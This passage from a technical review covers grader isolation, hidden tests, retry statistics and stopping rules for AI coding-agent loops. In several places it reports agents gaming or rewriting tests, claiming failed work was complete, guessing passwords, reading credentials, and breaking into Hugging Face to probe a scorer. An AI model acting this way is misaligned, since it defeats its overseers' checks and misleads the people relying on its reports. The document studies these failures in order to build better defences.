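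An owner who runs a finished model cannot retrain it, so a monitor can only reject a suspicious run or alert a person, and its detection rate matters more. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86 to 89 percent of the gaming in short programs but only 42 to 65 percent in larger projects. In one case, the monitor accepted compatibility with older versions as the reason a program followed a wrong test.

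### A grader the worker cannot reach

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a thorough separation between worker and grader. Their benchmark has 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. The agent gets two to four hours for each request and builds on its own earlier code. Every request has its own grader, which works roughly like this:

1. It receives a copy of the agent's workspace in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs.
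2. It builds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any ready-built version.
3. It runs the program under a restricted account that can neither read the expected results nor write to the file that holds the score.
4. It stops every process that the agent's code has started, and only then computes the score.
5. It gives no credit if the build fails, if fewer tests run than it expected, or if grading takes too long.

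The restricted account is necessary because the grader has to run the worker's program to test it. A separate container keeps the worker out during its session, but the worker's code enters that container for grading. Without further limits, the code could do whatever the grader can do. The last rule prevents a program from passing merely because the tests never ran.

Zeng and colleagues also limit what an agent gains by reading or memorising. In 56 of the 69 projects, the agent can reach only the model it runs on over the network. When the task is to make code faster, the grader generates new inputs at grading time and uses separate sets to check correctness and speed. Some official test suites are public, so the graders for those projects add altered versions of the tests whose answers the agent cannot have seen.

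*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark in which a model grades the work, keeps the grading criteria out of the container until the agent's turn has ended. The grader ignores any instruction files the agent has left in the workspace, and the score comes directly from the grader's output instead of from a file that the agent could modify. The grader receives the test results together with the agent's changes, so it can detect whether the agent has rewritten the tests.

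Isolation of this kind protects the verdict from interference but does not improve the check itself. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that an agent can respect every boundary and still exploit a weak criterion.

### How much to keep secret

Hiding tests from the worker keeps it from fitting its program to them. In SpecBench, agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but often far fewer of the held-out ones. However, hidden tests don't help the worker find its mistakes.

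One run in Multi-step SWE illustrates both points. Claude Fable 5.1 had to write software that lays out web pages. Its program passed every public test but got the size of one type of element wrong. The hidden tests caught the error because they included 22 cases of that type, while the public tests included only two. The agent had stopped work without knowing that anything was wrong.

In 52 percent of the failed requests, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. For six of the nine models, the typical failed request used only 24 to 37 percent of the time allowed. Zeng and colleagues found that agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and that an agent's own tests repeat its misreading of the specification. More public tests might have kept these agents working, but the study did not vary the number of public tests.

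A compromise is to let the agent query the hidden tests without reading them. In *BackendForge* (2026), agents building web services could request a verdict as they worked. The verdict gave only pass or fail and, for a failure, whether it occurred during the build, startup or testing. Success rates rose, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still failed 49 of 56 tasks. On one of them, it received nine failures, found no further fixes to try and submitted a program it had identified as wrong, although it could have made more queries. A bare failure verdict gave the agent almost no help in locating the fault.

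Hidden tests can also reject valid work, and secrecy makes such errors harder to notice. Zeng and colleagues cite a review of SWE-bench in which annotators flagged 61.1 percent of the sampled tasks because their tests might reject correct solutions. The Qwen Team found tests that expected a spelling mistake in the program's output. A worker that can read such a test may report it, but if the test is hidden, the worker will probably fail and the loop will send it back to change a correct program.

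The owner can avoid much of this problem by publishing the requirements and hiding the test cases. In Multi-step SWE, the instructions and the hidden tests come from the same material wherever possible, such as a published standard or the behaviour of an existing program. The tests check almost only the finished program's external behaviour, so they do not penalise an unusual but correct design. Many tasks also include public practice tests. In the shop, the owner would give the worker the full pricing rules and hide only some of the test orders.

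When a check is hidden, agents may try to find out how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were trying to satisfy a condition they had read about online but that OpenAI's scorer did not apply, so their efforts could not improve their scores.

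A worker that cannot pass honestly needs another way to end the task. In one experiment, *ImpossibleBench* told agents to submit a set phrase asking for human help if they found an error in the task, which ended the run immediately. On the contradictory tasks, this cut GPT-5's gaming from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For the two OpenAI models, at least, most of the gaming seems to have depended on the lack of an honest way to end the task.

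The shop's owner can combine these measures. The worker gets the pricing rules, read-only copies of the existing tests, and permission to stop and report a test that seems wrong. A separate grader holds another set of orders, priced by the same rules, and runs the rebuilt program on them. Those orders stay secret if the grader only reports to the owner at the end. But if its verdict also decides whether the worker must try again, the worker learns a little about them from each failure and gets another chance to pass by luck.

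## Repeated attempts against an imperfect check

A short calculation shows how often a loop returns a program that passed by luck. Suppose each attempt by the shop's worker is correct with probability p. The check accepts a wrong program with probability a (its false acceptance rate) and rejects a correct one with probability b (its false rejection rate). The loop throws away every program the check rejects and tries again, so only the accepted attempts matter. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

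P(correct | accepted) = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

Suppose a check accepts 5 percent of wrong programs and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. If the worker succeeds on one attempt in ten, 67 percent of the accepted programs are correct. If it succeeds on one in a hundred, only 15 percent are.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more attempts do not change the chance that an accepted program is correct. They do make it more likely that the loop accepts something. If s is the denominator, the chance that the check accepts any given attempt, then the loop accepts something within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the product of the two expressions is the exact probability of ending with a correct result. The table applies this to a limit of 20 attempts.

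| Chance of success per attempt | Loop returns a correct program | Loop returns a wrong program | Loop returns nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 1% | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| 0% (impossible task) | 0% | 64% | 36% |

On an impossible task, for instance one whose tests contradict the pricing rules, the loop still returns a program 64 percent of the time.

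For this check, reducing false acceptances helps more than reducing false rejections. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − b)/a, which is 18 here. If p is 1 percent, eliminating false rejections would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 15 to 17 percent. Cutting false acceptances from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent, and cutting them to 0.1 percent would raise it to 90 percent.

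### Why later passes are worse

For a single task, a pass on the hundredth attempt is as reliable as a pass on the first. Across many tasks, late passes are still less reliable than early ones, because the easy tasks finish early and the hard ones remain.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) on two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each exercise's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

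Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries can close the gap.

They also give a simple model of the decline, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The worker solves easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the total, 87 percent of the time and hard tasks 13 percent of the time. The check accepts all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16 percent are wrong, compared with 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third (calculated from these values). The share rises because nearly all the tasks that remain after two rejections are hard.

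Whether another attempt is worthwhile then depends on how much harm a wrong result does. If a false acceptance does C times as much harm as a correct result does good, and computing is free, an attempt is worth making only when p(1 − b) > C(1 − p)a. If C is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. With the shop's check and C = 4, p has to be above 18 percent. When Stroebl and colleagues set this ratio to four in their experiment, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

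The decline was much more gradual for some models, such as the Code Llama family, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exercises are far smaller than the projects that agents now work on.

Newer work supports the basic result. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, the rate rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. An owner who measures a check's false acceptance rate with one worker therefore cannot assume that it holds for a better one. This is the rate a in the formula, whereas Stroebl and colleagues compared the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a stronger model despite its higher a, because it writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if GPT-4o solved 85 percent of the exercises and Vicuna 10 percent,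 about 5 percent of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 12 percent of Vicuna's.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, directly tested the prediction about late passes. They had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems up to eight times each, and a program accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. Mathematicians with doctorates then reviewed 100 accepted responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group each response came from.

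| When the first accepted response appeared | Accepted responses that the mathematicians judged wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

The difference between the first two groups could be chance, but the difference between the first and the last is too large to be. When two language models graded 1,000 responses per group, the trend was the same but the rates were much lower, at 7 to 13 percent for one model and 12 to 24 percent for the other. The rates are high partly because a response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which the model graders were instructed to count as a failure. Rao and colleagues also left out problems that the model got right on both of its first two attempts, so the 28 percent does not apply to easy problems in general.

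### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent, with the same p and a each time. Agent loops rarely meet this assumption, because they usually include the failures in the next instruction. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), which studies how to divide a budget of attempts among many tasks, explicitly excludes such retries from its model.

Feedback is meant to raise p. When the shop's worker learns that one order is off by a cent, it can look at the rounding. But the same message can also raise a, because it shows the worker what the check tests for. Suppose feedback triples p from 10 to 30 percent and quadruples a from 5 to 20 percent. The loop now accepts three times as many attempts, and 66 percent of the accepted programs are correct, almost the same as before. Feedback increases that share only if it raises the odds of success by a larger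 factor than it raises a. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised both honest successes and gaming by a few points.

Attempts can also be too similar. If the worker submits the same wrong program twenty times, a fixed set of tests gives the same result each time, so the program has one chance to pass by luck instead of twenty.

An average false acceptance rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose one task in twenty has tests that accept anything, and the tests for the other nineteen never accept a wrong program. The average rate is still 5 percent, but only 5 percent of impossible tasks will ever pass, however long the loop runs. So without feedback, the 64 percent in the table is the worst case for a check with that average. Real test suites fall between these two cases. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the effect they found to a subset of exercises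 with poor tests.

### Scores that rise while quality does not

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which feedback raised the judge's scores without improving the essays being revised. The same model acted as author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and commented on it, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers started from 23 human-written essays and produced 92 series of revisions with each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

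With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last version. Human scores kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores improved in the later rounds.

A second copy of the judge, which saw only the current essay, stayed close to the human scores. This means GPT-3.5 could grade these essays reasonably well, and the inflation came from taking part in the loop. The researchers suspected that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. To test this, they varied how many earlier rounds each could see. The judge's scores clearly differed from the human scores when both saw the same number of rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant when one saw more than the other, which fits their hypothesis. The models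 are old and the essays few, but the result is a reason for an owner to start the judge in a new session each round, which takes little effort.

### Keeping the best score

Some loops keep the candidate with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. Suppose a judge scores 100 versions of the shop's help page, all of which deserve a 70, and its scores have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the 100 errors will average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 points, so the winning page will score about 80 even though it deserves a 70. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000.

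Judges make errors of this kind. In one series that Pan and colleagues print in full, the author returned an essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7.

If the pages differ in quality, choosing the highest score finds better ones but still exaggerates how good they are. Let V be the variance of true quality among the candidates and E the variance of the scoring errors. When both are normally distributed, the fraction V/(V + E) of the winner's lead over the average is real, which is half when quality varies as much as the errors do. The owner can get a score without this exaggeration by scoring the winner again on new tests or with a new judge, because the errors in the new score did not affect the choice.

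Wahi's generator showed that errors concentrated among the top scorers can make the highest scorer worse than a random pick, whereas random errors that affect all candidates alike do not. Iyengar derives that, in general, as the number of candidates grows, the result depends only on how accurate the scores are at the very top of the scale.

In practice, a scorer can do better than language-model judges on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several automatic graders was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method was right only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single call to a judge.

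### How verdicts use up a held-out set

Once the separate grader's verdict determines whether the shop's worker tries again, the grader's secret orders are no longer strictly held out, because the final program depends on them. Counting the programs the worker could have ended up with gives an upper bound on the harm this can do.

Suppose the owner draws m test orders independently from the orders that customers place. Consider a program chosen without any knowledge of those tests. Its pass rate on the tests will be close to its true pass rate on all orders. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large error:

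P(test pass rate and true pass rate differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Now suppose the worker receives k verdicts of one bit each, such as pass or fail, before it submits its final program. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of verdicts. If we fix the worker's own random choices, each sequence leads to one final program, so there are at most 2^k candidates, all determined before the owner draws the tests. The chance that the tests misjudge at least one of them by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances, 2^k · 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives

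ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − d, the final program's pass rate on the tests is within ε of its true pass rate. For m = 1,000 and d = 5 percent:

| One-bit verdicts before the final program | Largest error in the pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 points |
| 10 | 7 points |
| 100 | 19 points |

With only forty tests, the bound is already 21 points before the worker has received any verdict.

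The argument comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which shows that short answers protect a data set because they limit what later steps can depend on. The bound describes the worst case, and a worker that isn't trying to exploit the verdicts will usually do much less damage.

A plain retry loop leaks less information about the tests than the formula suggests. It stops at the first pass, so every verdict before the last is a failure, and 100 attempts allow only 100 possible final programs instead of 2^100. Replacing k ln 2 with ln 100 lowers the bound from 19 points to about 6. More detailed feedback raises the bound. A report of how many of the 1,000 tests passed carries about ten bits, so ten such reports can raise it as much as 100 plain verdicts. A list of the failed tests can carry up to 1,000 bits, so the bound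 guarantees almost nothing after a single list.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to answer many more questions from the same held-out data. Their method, Thresholdout, assumes that the analyst has a second data set to use freely. In an agent loop, this would be the visible tests:

1. The worker develops its program with the visible tests and submits it.
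2. Software outside the worker compares the program's pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.
3. If the two rates are close, the software only confirms that they are.
4. If they are far apart, the program has probably adapted to the visible tests, and the software returns an estimate with random noise added.

Most answers then reveal almost nothing about the held-out tests. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out tests, as long as the number of programs that overfit stays within a limit that grows with the square of the number of tests. A related method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions and uses the same counting argument as the bound above.

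*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) has the narrower goal of keeping a machine-learning competition's leaderboard accurate while teams submit repeatedly. The Ladder gives a team a new score only when a submission beats its previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard stays the same. Because the method has to be accurate only about each team's best submission, it avoids a mathematical result that rules out accurate answers about every submission. Blum and Hardt also tested it on real submissions from a Kaggle competition. In the shop, the worker would get feedback only when it had a new best program.

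An agent loop has to meet several conditions before these guarantees apply:

- **Independent tests.** The owner has to draw the tests at random from the cases that matter. The shop could sample past orders. Programmers usually write a project's tests by hand, often several for one feature, and a hundred tests that fail together count for far fewer than a hundred.
- **No other route to the tests.** A log file or a detailed error message can reveal more than all the verdicts together. An owner who reads the failures and rewrites the worker's instructions passes on information too.
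- **One account for the whole loop.** A worker that keeps notes on disk carries what it has learned into the next run, so the owner has to count verdicts across runs. Parallel workers raise the same problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tests the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Twenty agents that each have their own leaderboard and share their findings are like one participant with twenty accounts.
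- **Enough tests.** In the same analysis, halving the Ladder's error takes about eight times as many tests. Forty will not do.

Even when a loop satisfies all of this, the methods protect only the accuracy of the pass rate. They cannot make up for kinds of orders missing from the secret set.

### When more attempts help

More attempts help most when the check almost never accepts wrong work. Iyengar proves that, with up to N attempts, false acceptances lower the chance of a correct result by at most N times the false acceptance rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, 20 attempts lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points through false acceptances. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs has a rate close to zero, so a loop can retry against it for as long as the owner is willing to pay.

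Suppose the shop's owner improved the check so that it accepted only 0.1 percent of wrong programs instead of 5 percent. With the same 20 attempts and a worker that succeeds one time in ten, the loop would return a wrong program less than 1 percent of the time, down from 32 percent. It would return a correct one 84 percent of the time, up from 63 percent, because wrong programs would rarely end the loop early.

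An extra attempt also helps little if the task is very easy or very hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the check is perfect, attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed with probability p(1 − p)^k, which is highest when p is 1/(k + 1). A tenth attempt adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance of success when p is 10 percent, but only 0.9 points when p is 1 percent and 0.1 points when p is 50 percent.

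The success rate across a set of tasks is a poor guide to p for any one of them. Llama-3-8B succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts at 128 MATH problems, according to Iyengar. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Bae used models' past results to direct attempts to problems they had some chance of solving. With a perfect check, this raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14 to 27 percent. On sets with pass rates between 1 and 9 percent, a false acceptance rate of 2 percent removed about 40 percent of the benefit, and a rate of 5 percent removed nearly all of it. A false rejection rate of 20 percent made almost no difference. Most of these models were small and old, but the pattern fits the retry formula.

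False rejections matter more when the loop has few attempts. Iyengar tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified with a language model as the check. With one attempt, agents fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs, but only 25.1 percent were both fixed and accepted, because the check rejected some correct repairs and the agents could not try again. The best policy was to use no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more. An owner who raises the retry limit should therefore also make the check stricter.

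Developers can spend money on extra checks instead of extra attempts. Extra checks help only if they lower the acceptance rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for right ones. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On GPQA, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, and with 64 candidates per question it raised success by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, the vote brought no improvement, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

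If a check has a gap that the worker keeps finding, retries and repeated votes will not close it. The longer searches in SpecBench, which often failed to make brittle programs less brittle, are probably an example. In such cases, the owner gains more from adding one test that covers the gap than from running another hundred attempts.

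## When a loop should stop

If more attempts won't help, the loop should end and record why. The shop's loop can end in five ways, and each calls for a different response from the owner.

| Ending | What happened in the shop | What the owner can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified complete | The script ran every test on the final program, and all of them passed | Use the program |
| Stalled | Recent rounds brought the program no closer to passing | Try a new session, another model or a smaller task |
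| Judged impossible | The worker showed that a test contradicts the pricing rules | Correct the test or the rules |
| Handed to a person | The worker needs a permission or a decision that only the owner can give | Give it and resume the run |
| Out of budget | The last permitted restart ended without a pass | Read the record and decide whether to pay for more |

A loop whose only outcomes are "done" and "try again" responds to every obstacle with another attempt. If a test contradicts the pricing rules, the worker can only keep failing or find a dishonest way to pass. If the worker has repaired the program but cannot run the tests, it would overstate the result by reporting "done", and trying again would waste money.

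Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle obstacles in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced one of twelve faults into the agent's environment. The right response depended on the fault. If the source folder was write-protected, the agent needed outside help. If the agent could not read the tests, it was supposed to save its repair and report it as unverified. If a command failed once, the agent only needed to retry it. In one condition the bug was already gone, and the agent was supposed to say so.

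Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. When a fault required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6 percent of runs, but 33.5 percent still used all 80 steps. The evidence was typically complete after seven or eight steps. Some agents guessed passwords, read protected credentials or disabled tests, and every such attempt the researchers detected came after the evidence was complete. Evidence counted as complete when the tool outputs met a rule the researchers had written for each fault, so a model may have received the evidence without concluding that it needed help.

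### Completion rules on hard cases

Every common completion rule can end a run too early or keep it going after the work is done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls these errors premature termination and termination miss.

| Rule | Stops too soon | Continues for nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker signals completion, for example with a phrase | An agent declares a phone connection fixed at 27.5 Mbps when the task requires 200 | The worker has finished but reports an earlier stage |
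| The task list is empty | Nobody listed orders with two discount codes | The worker skips an item it considers optional, and the loop waits for it |
| All tests pass | No test contains two discount codes | A test needs a server that has shut down |
| A second model approves | The model approves an answer that lacks support | The model rejects a fully supported answer |
| Two signals from the worker agree | The worker wrongly believes it has finished and gives both | The worker has finished but gives only one |

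The phone connection example comes from *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026). They examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 normally stop on a signal from the model. To test how reliable such signals are, they had agents on tau2-bench end each message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task, then compared the tag with the state of the environment.

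GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the right stage in 87 to 89 percent of cases once the task was complete, but in only 6 to 12 percent while work was under way. Most of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed, which would only prolong a run, though some marked the task complete too early. GPT-6 Astra was always right during the work but only 48 percent of the time after completion, when its wrong tags all named an earlier stage. These figures for Astra ignore formatting that made its tags invalid under the strict rules. Astra would therefore rarely stop a loop too early, but it would often keep one running after the task was complete. The label may be part of the problem, because models seem to treat "completed" as meaning "the customer's problem is solved", which is not true when the correct ending is a transfer to a person.

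In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues found that agents required to print a completion marker had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. Only 1.6 percent of the marker runs ended on a premature claim of completion, while 22.7 percent ended because the marker was missing. The marker agents also received extra reporting instructions, so the difference may not come from the stopping rule alone.

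A task list can catch an agent that mistakes one stage for the whole job. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a research run that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis and said it was ready for the next instruction, but it had not run any experiments. A list with "run the experiment" still open would have sent it back to work. But lists also cause deadlocks. *Ralph for Claude Code*, an open-source tool for running Ralph loops, used to wait for low-priority items that the agent thought it could skip. Users can now put such items under an "Optional" heading, which the tool ignores when deciding whether to stop.

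Passing tests are usually stronger evidence than either signal, although they too led agents in Multi-step SWE to stop early. A second model can err in both directions. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) started agents partway through synthetic data tasks, such as looking up a value or computing a total, at checkpoints where the answer was either finished and supported or missing something the agent could still recover. A model that read the full record stopped 18 of 66 incomplete runs and did not stop 21 of 66 finished ones.

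Liu's alternative requires the agent to link each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. Ordinary software then checks that the result exists and concerns the right item and period, and recomputes the value. This system made neither error in 66 runs of each kind, while an existing controller stopped 40 of the incomplete runs too early. Liu's system also completed slightly more tasks than that controller, but needed about one extra decision per run. The tasks suited the method, since most of the faults were ones the checks had been designed to catch and each task came with a list of required answers, which a shop owner would first have to write.

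*Ralph for Claude Code* requires both at least two indications of completion in the agent's text and an explicit exit signal from the agent, so a message such as "phase complete, moving to next feature" doesn't end the run. Requiring both can only reduce premature stops compared with either condition alone, but it can also add unnecessary rounds. The reduction may be small here because both signals come from the same worker and are likely to be wrong together. It would be better to require a signal from the worker and a pass from the script.

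Backup rules can also undo the protection. An earlier version of the tool stopped after exactly five rounds in one mode, apparently because it counted signs of completion even when the agent had signalled that work remained, and a safety rule forced an exit when the count reached five. The tool still exits after three rounds spent only on tests, on the assumption that the features are complete. It would also exit if the agent had spent those three rounds failing to understand one test.

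### When another attempt is worth its cost

A loop that has not succeeded should continue as long as the expected gain from the next attempt exceeds its cost. Suppose a correct program is worth 100 to the shop's owner and each attempt costs 5. The check makes no errors, and every attempt has the same unknown chance p of success. Before the run, the owner considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

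Failures make low values of p more plausible. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

P(success | n failures) = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance is 50 percent before the first attempt, 10 percent after eight failures and 5 percent after eighteen. The expected gain, 100/(n + 2), exceeds 5 as long as n is below 18. After 18 failures it equals the cost, and the loop should stop. Under this rule the loop succeeds 95 percent of the time (18/19) and makes 3.5 attempts on average.

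To decide whether to stop, a loop only needs to consider the next attempt, because each failure lowers the chance of success while every attempt uses the same resources. Once the next attempt is not worth making, no later one will be, because the loop would reach it only after more failures. Until then, making one more attempt is better than stopping, whatever happens afterwards.

The limit of 18 depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show. Each changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

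| Change | Expected gain from the next attempt | Stop after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100/(n + 2) | 18 failures |
| First attempts succeed 10% of the time on average | 100/(n + 10) | 10 failures |
| A person will otherwise do the repair for 60 | 60/(n + 2) | 10 failures |
| The check accepts 5% of wrong programs, each doing harm of 100 | (100 − 5(n + 1))/(n + 2) | 9 rejections |

The 10 percent row uses the prior Beta(1, 9), which gives more weight to low values of p. In the row with a person, the owner gets a correct program either way, so another success saves only the 60. In the last row, each additional attempt has a smaller chance of being correct and a larger chance of being wrong but accepted.

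The one-step rule can stop a loop too early when the worker learns between attempts. Suppose the next attempt has only a 2 percent chance of success but will produce an error message that raises the following attempt's chance to 50 percent. The next attempt alone has an expected gain of 2 and costs 5, so the rule would stop the loop. The two attempts together are worth 0.02 × 100 − 5 + 0.98 × (50 − 5), or about 41, so the loop should continue. If the worker would instead submit the same program again, the next attempt has no chance of success, and the loop should stop or change something.

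### Predicting that a run will fail

An owner can also stop an attempt early if it is likely to fail. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models as monitors on finished coding runs, labelled by whether the repair had passed. Every three steps, the monitor reads the latest actions and their results and estimates the chance of failure. The run ends if that estimate is above a fixed threshold.

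Let g be the share of running costs that early stops save, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor kills by mistake. Stopping early lowers the cost per solved task only if

g > m + r.

An accurate monitor can cost more than it saves. On 425 runs of SWE-bench Verified that cost $28.44 in total, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have cost $33.20. A small monitor cost $0.44 and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5 percent, while keeping 99 percent of the successful runs.

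The cost per solved task leaves out what a solution is worth. In those 425 runs, the monitor saved about $1.50 and lost three successful repairs (calculated from the reported rates). An owner with a fixed list of bugs would benefit only if a repair was worth less than about 50 cents. On a harder benchmark, the same monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 24 percent, but it stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. That can make sense if the owner has a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar tasks, but not if these particular tasks need doing.

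The detector in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the share of otherwise successful runs that it must allow to finish. It reads the model's internal activations, which customers of closed models can't access.

Agents can also judge their own chances of success, but they tend to be optimistic. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed finished runs turn by turn and asked the model that produced each run how much more budget it needed, or whether success had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, models still considered success feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping each run the first time the model judged success impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings appear to leave out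 the tokens used to question the model at every turn.

### Detecting a stall

Simple software can also check for signs that a worker has stopped making progress. The usual signs are repeated actions, an unchanged state, and no gain on a measure the worker can't control, though each of these can mislead.

**Repeated actions.** Osmani suggests stopping when a command has run a third time with no change from the second. This tolerates one of the temporary faults used by Chen and colleagues, in which the agent's environment failed twice and then recovered. Stopping at the second identical failure would have ended the run one try too early. A worker waiting for a slow deployment also has good reason to repeat a command. Osmani's rule would not stop a worker that fails in varied ways. In one run, an agent that could not write to a folder retried the write, sought higher privileges, edited a throwaway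 copy and disabled a test, without getting any closer to a repair.

A loop can stop when its state no longer changes. *Ralph for Claude Code* halts after three rounds without file changes or five with the same error. It once failed to count changes the worker had committed to the project's history during a round, so productive rounds could look idle. The file-change rule may also stop a worker that is still reading an unfamiliar codebase. A worker that switches between two wrong versions never triggers this rule, because it changes the files every round. By default, the tool tries again after 30 minutes, which helps if a service was down but not if the worker is stuck.

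A loop can stop when its work no longer improves an outside measure. In one of Osmani's example goals, the agent aborts if two consecutive turns fail to improve a page's measured speed. The right number of turns depends on how steadily the work usually progresses. If a worker improves the measure in a random half of its turns, a two-turn rule would stop it within ten turns 86 percent of the time, and a three-turn rule 51 percent of the time. Work that has to make the measure worse before improving it, such as replacing a large component, will trigger these rules even more often.

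A stall doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Liu's system normally checks whether another route remains before it declares a run stuck. When Liu removed this check, the system gave up on all 36 test cases in which an agent had repeated a call but could still recover. A loop can therefore respond to a stall by changing its approach, and stop if the new approach stalls too.

### Honest failure as an accepted result

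Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool for handing a task to a person and told them to use it for lasting problems they could not fix. The share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Undesired requests made after the evidence was complete, such as attempts to read credentials, fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. The effect was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. That model benefited more from software that detected the evidence and prompted a review. After the researchers repaired the environment, the model's success rate was 21.8 percent with these prompts and 7.6 percent without them.

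A worker with an easy exit may give up on hard tasks it could have solved. Some agents did hand over tasks that would have recovered, but the researchers describe these cases as few. The abort option in *ImpossibleBench* likewise did little harm on solvable tasks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found the opposite tendency, a strong "compulsion to act", which explicit instructions on when to quit could overcome. Stopping too late can also do harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that an agent that recognises a problem only after an irreversible action cannot repair the damage by correcting itself in words.

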